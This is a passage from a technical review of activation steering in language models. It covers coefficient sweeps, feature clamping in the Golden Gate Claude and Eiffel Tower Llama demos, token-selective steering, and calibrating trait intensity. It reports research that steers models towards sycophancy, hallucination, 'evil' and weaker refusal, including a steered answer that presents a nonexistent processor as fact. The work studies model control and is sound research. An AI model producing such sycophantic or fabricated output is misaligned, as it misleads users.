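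The averages also fit poorly with the sweep, in which personas and formatting peaked highest and personality traits peaked lower. Bas and Novak do not state which coefficient produced the averages, so the two results may come from different settings.

Steering produced much lower-quality text than prompting. Mean coherence was 49.3 with steering, a score typical of rambling text, and about 88 with prompting. Mean relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for a prompted GPT-4 model. The steering averages cover all trials, though, so they may include coefficients that no one would choose after a sweep. Requiring a minimum coherence score would reduce the loss in quality, but it would probably lower some of the trait scores too.

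#### Why more examples allow a larger coefficient

Bas and Novak also built vectors from different numbers of examples and tested them at coefficients from 1 to 10. In their illustration, the vegan persona, vectors from few examples peaked at a low coefficient, while those from many kept improving up to higher coefficients before breaking down. About ten examples were enough to find the direction, but a hundred or more allowed stronger steering.

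Averaging explains much of this. Suppose the true difference for a trait has length 3, and each pair of examples adds random noise of length 12. Averaging over n pairs reduces the noise to 12 ÷ √n, which is 3.8 for ten pairs and 1.2 for a hundred. The whole vector then has length √(3² + 3.8²) ≈ 4.8 with ten pairs and √(3² + 1.2²) ≈ 3.2 with a hundred.

At the same coefficient, both vectors move the activation equally far towards the trait, but the one built from a hundred pairs moves it much less in other directions. The model can therefore take a larger coefficient before its text breaks down. This also fits what Bas and Novak observed: the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank as they added more examples. The old limit will probably be too low for a vector rebuilt from more data, so the sweep is worth repeating.

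### Why the trait score falls when theory says it should rise

The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues predicts an S-curve that never turns down, whereas Bas and Novak found an inverted U. The two results measure different things. The theory uses the total probability of tokens that belong to the trait, whether or not they form a sentence. A judge with a detailed description of the trait scores how well an answer expresses it, and may give a low score once the text breaks down.

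The three-word example shows how a steadily rising curve can become an inverted U. The probability of a formal word was 0.26, 0.57, 0.87 and 1.00 at α = 1, 2, 3 and 5. Suppose 100%, 95%, 70% and 10% of answers are readable at those settings, and the judge gives credit only to readable ones. Multiplying each probability by the share of readable answers gives 0.26, 0.54, 0.61 and 0.10.

A judge that accepts any related word, like the one in the tests by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, can hide the fall. But the judge cannot be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues found a rise and then a fall without using one. They measured how much steering towards Paris raised the log-probability of words for Paris relative to words for Tokyo, and this effect rose and then fell even with strengths scaled to the activations. In the simplified theory, the gap between two such log-probabilities changes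 by the same amount for each unit of α, so it could not rise and then fall. Real models depart from the theory at high strengths because of normalization and because later layers receive unfamiliar activations.

The range of coefficients tested also matters. *PERSONA* tested coefficients of −1, 0, 1 and 2 on both ends of all five Big Five traits, and trait scores from three judges, each from a different company, rose with the coefficient. A range this narrow may cover only the rising side of an inverted U, so scores could fall at higher coefficients. Coherence can already be falling while trait scores rise. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), it fell as an altruism vector grew stronger.

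### Negative coefficients need their own sweep

Even if coefficients from 0 to 2.8 are usable, −2.8 may not be safe, and it may not weaken the trait by as much as 2.8 strengthens it. One reason is that the effect depends on the starting level. If a model shows a trait with a probability of 0.90, raising the log-odds by 2 brings the probability to 0.99, while lowering them by 2 brings it to 0.55, a change about four times as large.

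The starting level does not explain every case. Raj chose positive and negative coefficients separately, using multiple-choice questions, then had the four models write free-form answers to 24 prompts per behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
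| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering, but it fell about twice as far as it rose. Refusal fell with negative steering but did not rise with positive steering, although the scale left plenty of room for an increase. Hallucination rose slightly in both directions, perhaps because any disturbance makes a model less accurate.

Positive and negative steering can also fail differently. Some Llama 3.1 answers had not ended after 4,096 tokens, but only with negative steering for refusal and positive steering for hallucination. Raj excluded these cases before scoring, so the table slightly understates the damage from steering.

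### Prompts that ignore the vector or respond in reverse

Raj's free answers also show that a range chosen on multiple-choice questions may not suit ordinary writing. The same problem appeared in the Big Five study, where Llama 3.3 70B had to pick the five statements that described it best from ten about extraversion. Between α = −0.4 and α = 0.4, the best vector moved the choices from introverted to extraverted, in steps at unevenly spaced coefficients. The researchers saw little change in open-ended answers. When the prompt described an extraverted character, no coefficient in the range visibly changed even the choices. A sweep should therefore use the kinds of prompts and system instructions that the finished control will be used with.

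An average can also hide prompts on which the vector works backwards. Tan and colleagues showed this in 2024 with 40 multiple-choice datasets and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer showing the trait, at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a line to these differences and used its slope to measure how strongly steering affected the model's answer. In several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative slope, so a higher coefficient made the trait less likely on those questions.

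Part of the variation came from the answer format. On one corrigibility dataset, for example, steering worked better when the answer showing the trait was (B), even though the examples used to compute the vector had each letter equally often. Free text such as an email has no answer letters, so this bias may not matter there. But much of the variation had no such explanation, and some behaviours hardly responded to steering.

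Suppose a coefficient raises formality by 15 points on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 10 points on the rest. The average gain of 5 points makes the effect look weak and hides the drop on 40% of prompts. A larger coefficient might raise the average while lowering formality further on those prompts. Plotting a separate curve for each prompt during the sweep would reveal the split, and finding a better vector would then be safer than increasing the coefficient.

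## Clamping a feature and the obsessive output it can produce

Nearly all the steering vectors described so far came from texts that someone had sorted by trait, but a sparse autoencoder finds directions without sorted texts. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. People then label a feature by reading the texts where it is most active. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

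A feature's direction can serve as an ordinary steering vector. Templeton and colleagues did something slightly different, which they call clamping.

### How clamping works

For every token, in the user's message as well as in the answer, the program takes four steps:

1. It encodes the activation h as a list of feature activations f₁, f₂ and so on. None is negative, and nearly all are zero.
2. It replaces one of them, fⱼ, with a chosen value c and leaves the others alone.
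3. It decodes the edited list by multiplying each feature's direction by its activation and adding up the results.
4. It adds back the reconstruction error, which is the part of the original activation that the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

The last step, adding the error back, preserves the part of the activations that the reconstruction misses, which can be large. In Claude, the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, so the error could account for as much as 35%.

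Since only one feature changes, all the other terms cancel and the whole procedure reduces to

h ← h + (c − fⱼ)dⱼ

where dⱼ is the feature's direction. This is the familiar addition with a coefficient that the program recalculates for each token. In the invented example below, four tokens have different natural activations of the same feature.

| Natural activation | After adding 8 | After clamping to 8 | Amount that clamping adds |
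|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 18 | 8 | −2 |

Adding to a feature preserves its natural variation, so a token that had more of the feature still has more of it afterwards. Clamping removes that variation and can even weaken the feature where it was already strong. The two methods do exactly the same thing on tokens where the feature is inactive, which includes almost all ordinary text if the concept is narrow. The difference grows once the steered model starts writing about the concept, because its own words then activate the feature.

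Templeton and colleagues state clamping values as multiples of the highest activation they recorded for the feature in the autoencoder's training data. They typically tried values from −10 to 10. A negative value adds the feature's direction in reverse, although the encoder never produces one. They usually needed values outside the feature's natural range to get interesting results, and they suspect this is because related features are normally active together, while clamping changes only one of them. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

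### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known example is feature 34M/31164353. The texts that activate it most strongly are nearly all about the Golden Gate Bridge, and it also responds to the bridge in other languages and in photographs. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum had a milder effect, making the model mention a bridge in an answer that would otherwise not have included one.

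In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model for 24 hours under the name Golden Gate Claude. Most of its replies mentioned the bridge, whether or not it was relevant. Anthropic said the model would recommend spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and would write a love story about a car that could not wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. If a user asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably say that it looked like the Golden Gate Bridge. The announcement does not include the clamping value, so the demo may not have used the tenfold figure from the paper's example.

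The feature's label fits only its strongest activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the typical text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge, and estimates from a graph that clearly relevant activations are less than 10% of the total. Templeton and colleagues had already noticed that weaker activations include other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks, but argued that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. That is a fair defence of the demo, but a slider also has to work at its lower settings, where half the activation may bring in a different subject instead of half as much of the bridge.

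### Why obsession is different from high intensity

A person who is extremely enthusiastic about the Golden Gate Bridge can still answer a tax question without mentioning it. A model prompted to show that enthusiasm can do the same, because it can still adjust where the trait appears to fit the context. Clamping activates the feature at every token, including those in the tax question. Clamping at ten times the maximum also makes the feature far more active than it was in any of the recorded texts.

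*Steer Like the LLM* measured how unevenly a prompt acts across tokens. The researchers took answers that Llama-3.2-3B had written under an instruction to be sycophantic, ran each one through the model with and without the instruction, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The size of the difference at each token shows how strongly the instruction acts there. It was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, and other traits and models gave similar results. Steering with a fixed coefficient adds a vector of the same size at every token, so it cannot reproduce this pattern at the steered layer.

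The later layers can partly make up for this. At the steered layer, a constant push left the activations further from the prompted ones than the unsteered activations were, but a few layers later the steered activations were closer. This may be why moderate steering can produce a sensible answer even though it applies the same push to every token. At extreme strengths the correction fails. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in the limit of increasing strength, the output no longer depends on the prompt.

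How well a constant push works also depends on the trait. It suits formality fairly well, because a formal letter is formal throughout, but it suits a bridge poorly, because very few sentences should mention one. Even so, steering towards a manner of writing can make the model write about that manner instead of in it. In *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a small test run in January 2025, a Llama model had to write a story about a magical forest while steered to be more creative. Its answer began "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark ideas".

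### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Reproducing the Golden Gate demo on a small open model proved difficult. Louapre (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a feature for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15 of 32 in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*. The feature's highest recorded activation was 4.77, so five to ten times that would have been about 25 to 50, but anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

Louapre could not explain why Claude tolerated so much more. A feature's maximum may be a poor unit for comparing models, for the same reason that a raw coefficient is. Ten times the maximum is about three times the length of a typical activation at that layer in Llama, but it may have been much smaller relative to a typical activation in Claude.

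To find a better value, Louapre first added the feature's direction at strengths from 0 to about 14 and tested each on 50 prompts. A judge scored every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the tower, for following the instruction and for fluency. Below 5, the model's behavior barely changed. Between 5 and 10, the model mentioned the tower more often, but its scores for following the instruction and for fluency dropped abruptly. At higher strengths, it stopped mentioning the tower and wrote strings such as "E E E E E". The best setting was 8.5, about half the length of a typical activation.

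Even this narrow range varied with the prompt, and no single setting suits both of these questions. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at 8 and wrote gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

#### Steering against a prompt

Louapre then ran 400 other prompts, either with steering at 8.5 or with a system prompt requiring every response to mention the Eiffel Tower. Louapre combined each answer's three scores into their harmonic mean (3 divided by the sum of 1/score), which counts as zero if any score is zero. The system prompt averaged 1.67 out of 2, and steering averaged 0.44.

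The separate averages for steering look mediocre, at 1.03 for the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency, but the harmonic mean of the three scores averages only 0.44. Each score is 0, 1 or 2, so an answer with no zeros has a harmonic mean of at least 1. At least 56% of the answers must therefore have scored zero on something.

The goal of this test was a kind of obsession, and prompting produced it better than steering did. So a prompt can also put an irrelevant subject into every answer, but the result reads differently. Louapre remarks that the prompted model seemed to be ticking a box, including its reference without integrating it naturally into the answer. Golden Gate Claude, by contrast, built its love story around the bridge.

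#### Clamping against adding

Clamping the feature to 8.5 made the model mention the tower in more answers than adding 8.5 did, with no loss of fluency. This is slightly puzzling, because under Anthropic's formula clamping to 8.5 never adds more than 8.5, and it adds less wherever the feature is already active. Louapre offers two explanations, neither of which has been tested. Clamping may keep the feature from building up too much as the model processes its own mentions of the tower. It may also counteract other features that suppress the concept, since the model sometimes seemed to correct itself with sentences like "No, actually I'm not."

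AxBench, a benchmark from January 2025, had instead found that adding worked better for Gemma models. It also ranked steering with autoencoder features among the least effective methods it compared. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes that ranking. It clamps features in the same way as Anthropic and concludes that they can outperform simple baselines.

Repetition was a large part of the problem with the steered Llama. Louapre reduced it without changing the feature, by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 and penalising tokens the model had already used. The text became more fluent, and the tower appeared as often as before. Steering two or eight Eiffel Tower features at once, in several layers, helped only slightly, perhaps because the features were largely redundant.

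### The moderate range and its side effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) looked for a range in which steering changes behaviour without making the model less capable. The team steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test held up between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell sharply outside that range. A test of medical questions gave a similar range. If these strengths are multiples of each feature's maximum, as in the earlier paper, the tenfold clamp on the bridge feature was twice the upper limit of that range.

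*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) includes an example of how output becomes obsessive. The model was asked to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and", and the feature was for awareness of gender bias.

| Strength | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 0 | Six ordinary completions, some with "he" and some with "she" |
| 5 | One completion with "she", then a comment on women and men in nursing |
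| 12 | No completion, only remarks about the number of men who teach in elementary schools |

At 5, the model still does what the user asked but adds an unrequested comment. At 12, it writes about the feature's subject instead and no longer mentions the nurse, though the text is still mostly readable.

Steering had side effects even within the moderate range. Raising the gender feature's strength from −5 to 5 increased a score for gender bias by 10%, but it also increased a score for age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, whereas a feature for immigrants taking jobs changed it by only 3.9%. Anthropic notes that researchers had identified the features by the texts that activate them, which may not match what the features do when steered. A feature for neutrality, however, reduced bias in all nine categories tested with little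 apparent loss of capability.

Prompts also had side effects. In the appendix, instructions to hold various views on abortion changed the model's answers about immigration. Stronger wording also did not always have a stronger effect. A prompt describing someone "generally" opposed to abortion led to anti-abortion answers 83% of the time, compared with 68% for someone "strongly" opposed. The prompts differed by whole sentences, so the intensity word alone may not explain the reversal.

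### Auto Steer and a plain request

Choosing a feature and its value by hand is slow. Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, chooses both automatically from a request such as "be funny". It generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the features that distinguish the two sets, and optimises a target value for each feature. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) compared Auto Steer with putting the request in the prompt.

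One study combined 14 behaviours with 171 MMLU questions and prompted two Llama models to reason before answering. A judge rated behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5.

| Model and measure | No request | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 8B, coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 8B, correct answers | 64% | 66% | 46% | 53% |
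| Llama 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 70B, coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 70B, correct answers | 86% | 87% | 73% | 79% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the prompt did, but it greatly reduced coherence and accuracy. These drops were largest for behaviours that exam answers do not normally show. When steered to be humorous, the 8B model answered only 32% of questions correctly and scored 1.4 for coherence.

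Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. The table supports this only weakly, because the prompt had little effect. It raised the behaviour score by 0.02 on the 70B model, and a method that changes almost nothing will preserve accuracy. Scores for some of the 14 behaviours also had little room to rise. For example, unsteered answers already scored 4.9 for professionalism. The tests used Auto Steer only at its default strength, and a lower strength might have reduced accuracy less.

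The earlier test in *Mind the Coherence Gap* used 30 prompts for each of ten behaviours. These prompts were more varied than the later study's exam questions and included requests for stories and personal advice. Prompting matched or beat Auto Steer on most behaviours while keeping the text coherent. The exam questions may therefore partly explain why prompting had a weak effect in the later study.

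The spread of the scores is more worrying than the averages for anyone who wants a moderate amount of a trait. In the later study, behaviour scores clustered at 1 and 5 with every method. A mean of 3.34 came largely from answers that either didn't follow the request at all or followed it completely.

### Limiting where the push applies

Turning the strength down is the simplest remedy for obsessive output, but it also weakens the trait where it is wanted. More recent methods keep the strength but apply it to fewer tokens. Anthropic had suggested one version of this in 2024, steering only the answer and not the user's question.

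*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes Prefix Steering, which applies a constant coefficient to the first few positions and then stops. The shortest prefix is a single position, the last token of the input. The effect can persist after steering stops, through the words already written. The paper also describes a gentler schedule, in which the coefficient falls linearly to zero.

#### Steering where the trait is missing

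In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steer only the tokens that need it. Their simpler method measures how far each token's activation already points in the desired direction and steers the tokens that fall below a threshold. They set the threshold so that a chosen share of tokens, such as half, gets steered.

Their second method also takes recent tokens into account. It steers each token with probability

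p = p₀ + κ₁e + κ₂ē

limited to between 0 and 1. Here e is the current token's shortfall from a target level, ē is a running average of recent shortfalls, and the other three numbers are fixed settings. With invented settings of p₀ = 0.5, κ₁ = 0.1 and κ₂ = 0.3, take a token with a shortfall of 1. If the text has been close to the target until then, so that ē is 0.1, the probability is 0.63. If the text has lagged for some time and ē is 0.9, it is 0.87. A brief dip therefore attracts less steering than a long one.

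When they steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B towards fear or sadness, this second method achieved 89% to 92% of the full effect with about half the tokens. A separate test steered Gemma away from toxic language while it followed ordinary instructions, and measured the quality of the text:

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 0.01 |
| Half, by current and recent need | 23.9 | 0.01 |
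| Half, by current need only | 24.5 | 0.02 |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 0.04 |
| All | 41.2 | 0.09 |

Steering a random half of the tokens avoids much of the damage, and choosing the tokens by need avoids nearly all of it. But the two tests had different goals, so they do not show that a model can become almost as sad as with full steering and still write this well.

The rule steers hardest at the tokens furthest from the concept, which suits some traits better than others. It makes sense to steer a sad text where it has become too cheerful, but the tokens furthest from the Golden Gate Bridge are mostly ones where the bridge does not belong. The related method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) has the same limitation if used for a topic. It uses a classifier to decide whether to steer each token, and sets the strength by the activation's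 position along the steering direction.

#### Steering where the trait belongs

Steering a model without making it obsess over a topic requires some test of relevance. Anthropic's 2024 study proposed changing one feature only when another is active. A later method called DSPA takes a similar approach, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). It reads the prompt's features in the early layers, then uses a learned map to choose which steering features to switch on in later layers. A bridge feature could in principle stay off during a question about tax and switch on for one about San Francisco.

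*Steer Like the LLM* learns the right places from prompting itself. Its formula is

h ← h + α·λ(h)·v

where λ(h) is a number that a small trained network computes from the token's own activation. During training, the network sees answers that the model wrote under an instruction to show the trait, and learns to imitate the instruction's effect on each token. The researchers set α to the judge's trait score for each answer. The intention is that λ learns only where to steer, while α controls how much, which is the division that a fixed coefficient lacks.

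On the *Persona Vectors* traits, with a single layer steered and coherence at 80, this brought the trait score to 98.8 on Llama-3.1-8B and 83.3 on Qwen2.5-7B, 9.8 and 8.5 points above the best fixed vectors. When the researchers trained a separate vector for every layer, constant coefficients did almost as well as token-specific ones, scoring 98.9 against 99.2 on Llama and 96.1 against 96.8 on Qwen. The traits tested were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, which can affect a whole answer. A narrow topic such as a bridge would be a harder test of whether the learned λ stays at zero where steering isn't needed.

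## Calibrating the coefficient to a requested intensity

A sweep shows which coefficients keep the text readable. Calibration then finds which of them gives a requested score, such as a formality of 40, by looking up that score on the response curve and reading off the coefficient.

### Reading a response curve backwards

Suppose a judge scores many emails for formality at each of five settings, with these invented results:

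| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 8 | 22 | 55 | 51 | 83 |
| Fitted score | 8 | 22 | 53 | 53 | 83 |

The mean dips between settings 2 and 3, so a request for 53 would match three points on the measured curve. If the dip is due to chance, the researcher needs to smooth it out before choosing a coefficient.

Isotonic regression fits the measured scores with the curve that never falls and has the smallest total squared error. When a score is lower than the one before it, the procedure replaces both with their average, so a 55 followed by a 51 becomes two 53s. Each score moves by 2 points, for a total squared error of 8. Lowering the 55 to 51 would also remove the dip, but with an error of 16. If the new average is lower than the score before it, the procedure includes that score in the average too, and continues until no score is lower than the one before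 it. Isotonic regression doesn't assume that the curve is straight or S-shaped.

Straight lines then join the fitted scores. A request for 40 falls between settings 1 and 2, and a request for 60 between settings 3 and 4:

1 + (40 − 22) ÷ (53 − 22) = 1.58

3 + (60 − 53) ÷ (83 − 53) = 3.23

A request for 53 matches every setting from 2 to 3, and 2 is the safest because it disturbs the model least. Requests for 5 and 90 are outside the measured range. The program should report them as unreachable, since the data don't cover settings below 0 or above 4.

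The flat stretch from 2 to 3 is probably an artefact, because a real response is more likely to rise slowly there. A variant called centred isotonic regression puts a single point in the middle of the stretch, at setting 2.5. The setting for the request of 40 then becomes 1.87 instead of 1.58, and the setting for 60 becomes 2.85 instead of 3.23. With only five settings to fit, the chosen setting depends noticeably on how the researcher draws the curve.

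A real reversal is a bigger problem. Suppose the text breaks down at setting 4 and scores 20 instead of 83. The procedure then pools the last three scores into an average of 42, so a request for 50 looks unreachable even though setting 2 scores 55. A request for 40 selects setting 1.9, where the emails would score about 52. The researcher should therefore drop the scores beyond the usable range before fitting the curve.

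### A calibrated controller for seven traits

Jin and colleagues apply this procedure to a trained controller called PersonaDose. In place of a fixed steering vector, it has a small network that reads the current activation and a description of the trait, and computes a direction in which to move the activation. The program follows this direction for a "flow time" T, which plays the role of the coefficient. It does so in three steps and recomputes the direction before each one:

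h ← h + (T ÷ 3) × v(h, t, c)

Here c is the description of the trait and t is the flow time elapsed. If v were constant, the three steps would add up to the ordinary h + Tv. Since v depends on h, two tokens can receive different pushes at the same T. One controller per language model handles all seven traits, and the language model itself does not change.

Each controller learned from 1,250 example answers, with 150 for each trait and 200 general ones. Every trait example scored at least 50 for its trait. During training, T varied at random between 0.5 and 2 while the target answer stayed the same, so the network never learned to match a value of T to a score, and that match comes entirely from calibration.

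For each trait, Jin and colleagues used ten questions for calibration and ten others for testing. They generated ten answers to each calibration question at each of 13 values of T from 0 to 3, for a total of 1,300 answers per trait. They then fitted the curve, looked up the settings for scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and generated new answers to the test questions. With four requested scores for each of seven traits, there were 28 requests per model.

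| Model | Reachable | Reachable, with coherence of at least 75 | Mean error | 95% interval for the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 of 28 | 19 of 28 | 6.1 | 5.4 to 8.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 of 28 | 20 of 28 | 6.2 | 5.5 to 11.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 of 28 | 13 of 28 | 4.7 | 4.1 to 8.7 |

The errors cover only the reachable requests, and the intervals overlap so much that the models may be equally accurate.

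Sycophancy on Qwen is one of the better cases:

| Requested score | T | Mean score on test questions | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 12.9 | 88.9 |
| 40 | 1.11 | 37.1 | 90.0 |
| 60 | 1.49 | 56.3 | 92.1 |
| 80 | 2.20 | 80.5 | 92.9 |

The average error is 3.6 points, and coherence does not decline. The settings are unevenly spaced. Raising the requested score from 20 to 40 takes 0.71 units of T, while raising it from 40 to 60 takes 0.37. Users don't see this uneven spacing if the slider is marked in requested scores.

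The worst cases are much less accurate. On Qwen, requests for hallucination scores of 60 and 80 gave 55.6 and 61.3, so raising the request by 20 points raised the score by only 5.7. On Llama, a request for 20 gave 38.3. Still, on all three models, a higher request gave a higher mean score for every trait with more than one reachable request.

On Llama, four of the six reachable requests for a score of 20 scored only 9 to 11, possibly because the calibration measurements were too far apart. All four sycophancy settings for Llama lie between 0.21 and 0.74, where the calibration had only a few measured points. Near the bottom of an S-curve, a straight line between two points runs above the curve, so it predicts a higher score than the setting produces. Measuring at smaller intervals in that range would show whether this is the cause.

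Many requested levels were unreachable because the model already showed more of the trait than requested. T cannot be negative, so the controller can strengthen a trait but not weaken it. Each model could reach only one of the four levels for optimism, and Gemma could reach none for hallucination. A user who wants a less optimistic answer than the default would need a control that can also weaken a trait.

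#### Calibrating an ordinary steering vector

Calibration doesn't require a trained controller. Jin and colleagues used the same procedure to calibrate ordinary steering vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination on Qwen. Nine of the 12 requests were reachable, and eight of those also met the coherence minimum. A version of the controller with further training succeeded on 11 of the 12.

The mean error was 8.2 points for the vectors and 6.2 for the controller, but these figures come from different sets of requests. A fairer comparison used 17 requests on Llama that both methods could attempt. With three other judges (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna), there was no clear difference in error, but the controller's answers scored 12 to 16 points higher for coherence. The controller's advantage therefore seems to be that it can express more of a trait while staying readable,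 not that it hits a target more accurately.

The controller's advantage over ordinary steering vectors depends on the trait. With coherence at 75 or more, the controller raised Qwen's evil score to 71.5, while ordinary vectors barely changed it. For hallucination, the controller reached 88.1, about ten points below the vectors' score.

A researcher could calibrate a number in a prompt in the same way, by measuring the intensity that "40 out of 100" produces and correcting for any difference from the intensity requested. Jin and colleagues did not test any verbal control, so their results cannot show whether the controller is more accurate than a well-chosen phrase.

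#### When the curve moves

A calibration is valid only for the system that produced it. A sycophancy score of 60 on Qwen required T = 1.49 before the further training and T = 0.87 after it. Jin and colleagues did not test T = 1.49 on the new controller, but that controller scored 80.6 at T = 1.18 and 95.6 at T = 2, so at T = 1.49 it would probably have scored between 81 and 96.

The same coefficient can also produce a different intensity when the task changes. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing preferences, tuned the coefficients on short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, and then used the same settings for emails and summaries. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries, while tweet-like style became stronger on both models. Part of the difference may come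 from the scoring, because a different judge with a five-point scale rated the emails and summaries.

#### Accurate averages, uneven answers

Individual answers still vary after calibration. In one example, a user asks how the "Quantium X7 processor", which does not exist, differs from earlier quantum computers. At requested hallucination scores of 40, 60 and 80, the updated Qwen controller gave answers that scored 8.6, 28.7 and 91.4. The first two warned that the processor might be fictional, and the third described its advantages as fact. The average scores over all the test answers rose much more gradually, from 43.3 to 51.0 to 64.5.

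### Correcting towards a target during generation

A calibrated coefficient is fixed before the model starts writing, whatever the prompt. The program could instead keep estimating how strong the trait will be in the finished text, and adjust the activations as it goes. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, do this with a method called Pre-Control. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who built sliders in *From Words to Widgets*.)

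The estimate comes from a value function, V(h), a small network that takes the activation at the current token and predicts the complete answer's score on a scale from 0 to 1. To train it, the researchers had the language model answer thousands of prompts and scored the answers with an existing reward model (a network trained to score answers). At each token, V learns to predict a mixture of the final score and its own predictions at later tokens. This lets V learn from unfinished answers without requiring many possible endings for each.

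While the model writes, the program compares V(h) with the target τ and changes the activation to shrink the squared difference:

h ← h − s × ∇(V(h) − τ)²

The gradient ∇ points in the direction that increases the squared difference fastest, so the minus sign moves h the other way. The step size s is a fixed setting. Written out, the change is

−2s × (V(h) − τ) × ∇V(h)

This adjustment weakens the trait when the prediction is too high and strengthens it when the prediction is too low, and it shrinks to zero as the prediction approaches the target.

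Suppose V predicts 0.80, the target is 0.50, and each gradient step removes a fifth of the remaining gap. The prediction moves to 0.74, 0.69 and 0.65, and the steps continue until the prediction is close enough to 0.50. On another prompt, where V already predicts 0.50, the activation does not change, whereas a fixed coefficient would shift the activation equally on both prompts.

The change happens at the final layer, so it affects later text only through the tokens the model picks. It also depends on the accuracy of V. If V wrongly predicts 0.50, the program stops even though the finished answer will miss the target.

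#### Five scores at once

Zhang and colleagues tested Pre-Control on Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini. For general questions, the target was a set of five scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For programming tasks, the five scores covered qualities such as readability and explanation. The value function predicts all five scores, and the program minimises the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and target scores.

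Steering succeeded if the answer matched all five scores exactly on a prompt where the unsteered answer had not. This is a strict test, because if each score matched independently 60% of the time, all five would match only 8% of the time. The table shows the results for Llama. "Distance" is the sum of the five errors, averaged over answers.

| Task and target | Success, numbers in the prompt | Success, fixed vector | Success, Pre-Control | Distance, unsteered | Distance, Pre-Control |
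|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 4-4-4-2-2 | 5.4% | 3.8% | 8.0% | 2.19 | 2.16 |
| General, 3-3-3-2-2 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 6.6% | 2.76 | 2.63 |
| Code, 3-3-3-3-3 | 6.8% | 12.7% | 17.5% | 2.29 | 2.08 |
| Code, 2-2-2-2-2 | 6.1% | 6.8% | 30.7% | 2.95 | 1.95 |

Pre-Control had the highest success rate in every row, but it missed the target most of the time. On general questions, it barely reduced the distance to the target. Only the last row shows a large improvement. These targets are also among the more common combinations in the data. For the rarer combination 4-4-4-3-3, Pre-Control succeeded 1.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the prompt.

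Pre-Control had an advantage in this comparison because the reward model that scored the answers had also supplied the scores for training V. The prompt defined each quality and each point on the scale but included no examples scored by that reward model. A few such examples might have narrowed the gap. The fixed vector was limited in a different way, since a single strength cannot set five qualities separately.

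In one successful case, the model was asked to explain a phrase about backup power in a data centre. Without steering, it gave a long breakdown followed by a summary, which scored 4-4-4-3-3. With a target of 3-3-3-2-2, it answered in two sentences. A user in a hurry might well prefer the shorter answer, although the reward model rates it as less helpful and less correct.

The repeated corrections take time. Generating 434 answers took 0.09 GPU hours with Pre-Control and 0.02 with a prompt. Calibration instead requires generating many answers in advance, but using the chosen coefficient then adds almost no time to generation.

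### Style vectors with a nearly straight response

Calibration would be much easier if the trait score changed linearly with the coefficient α, because two measurements would be enough. For example, if formality on a scale from 1 to 10 were 2 at α = −20 and 8 at α = 20, each unit of α would add 0.15, and a request for 6.5 would require α = 10.

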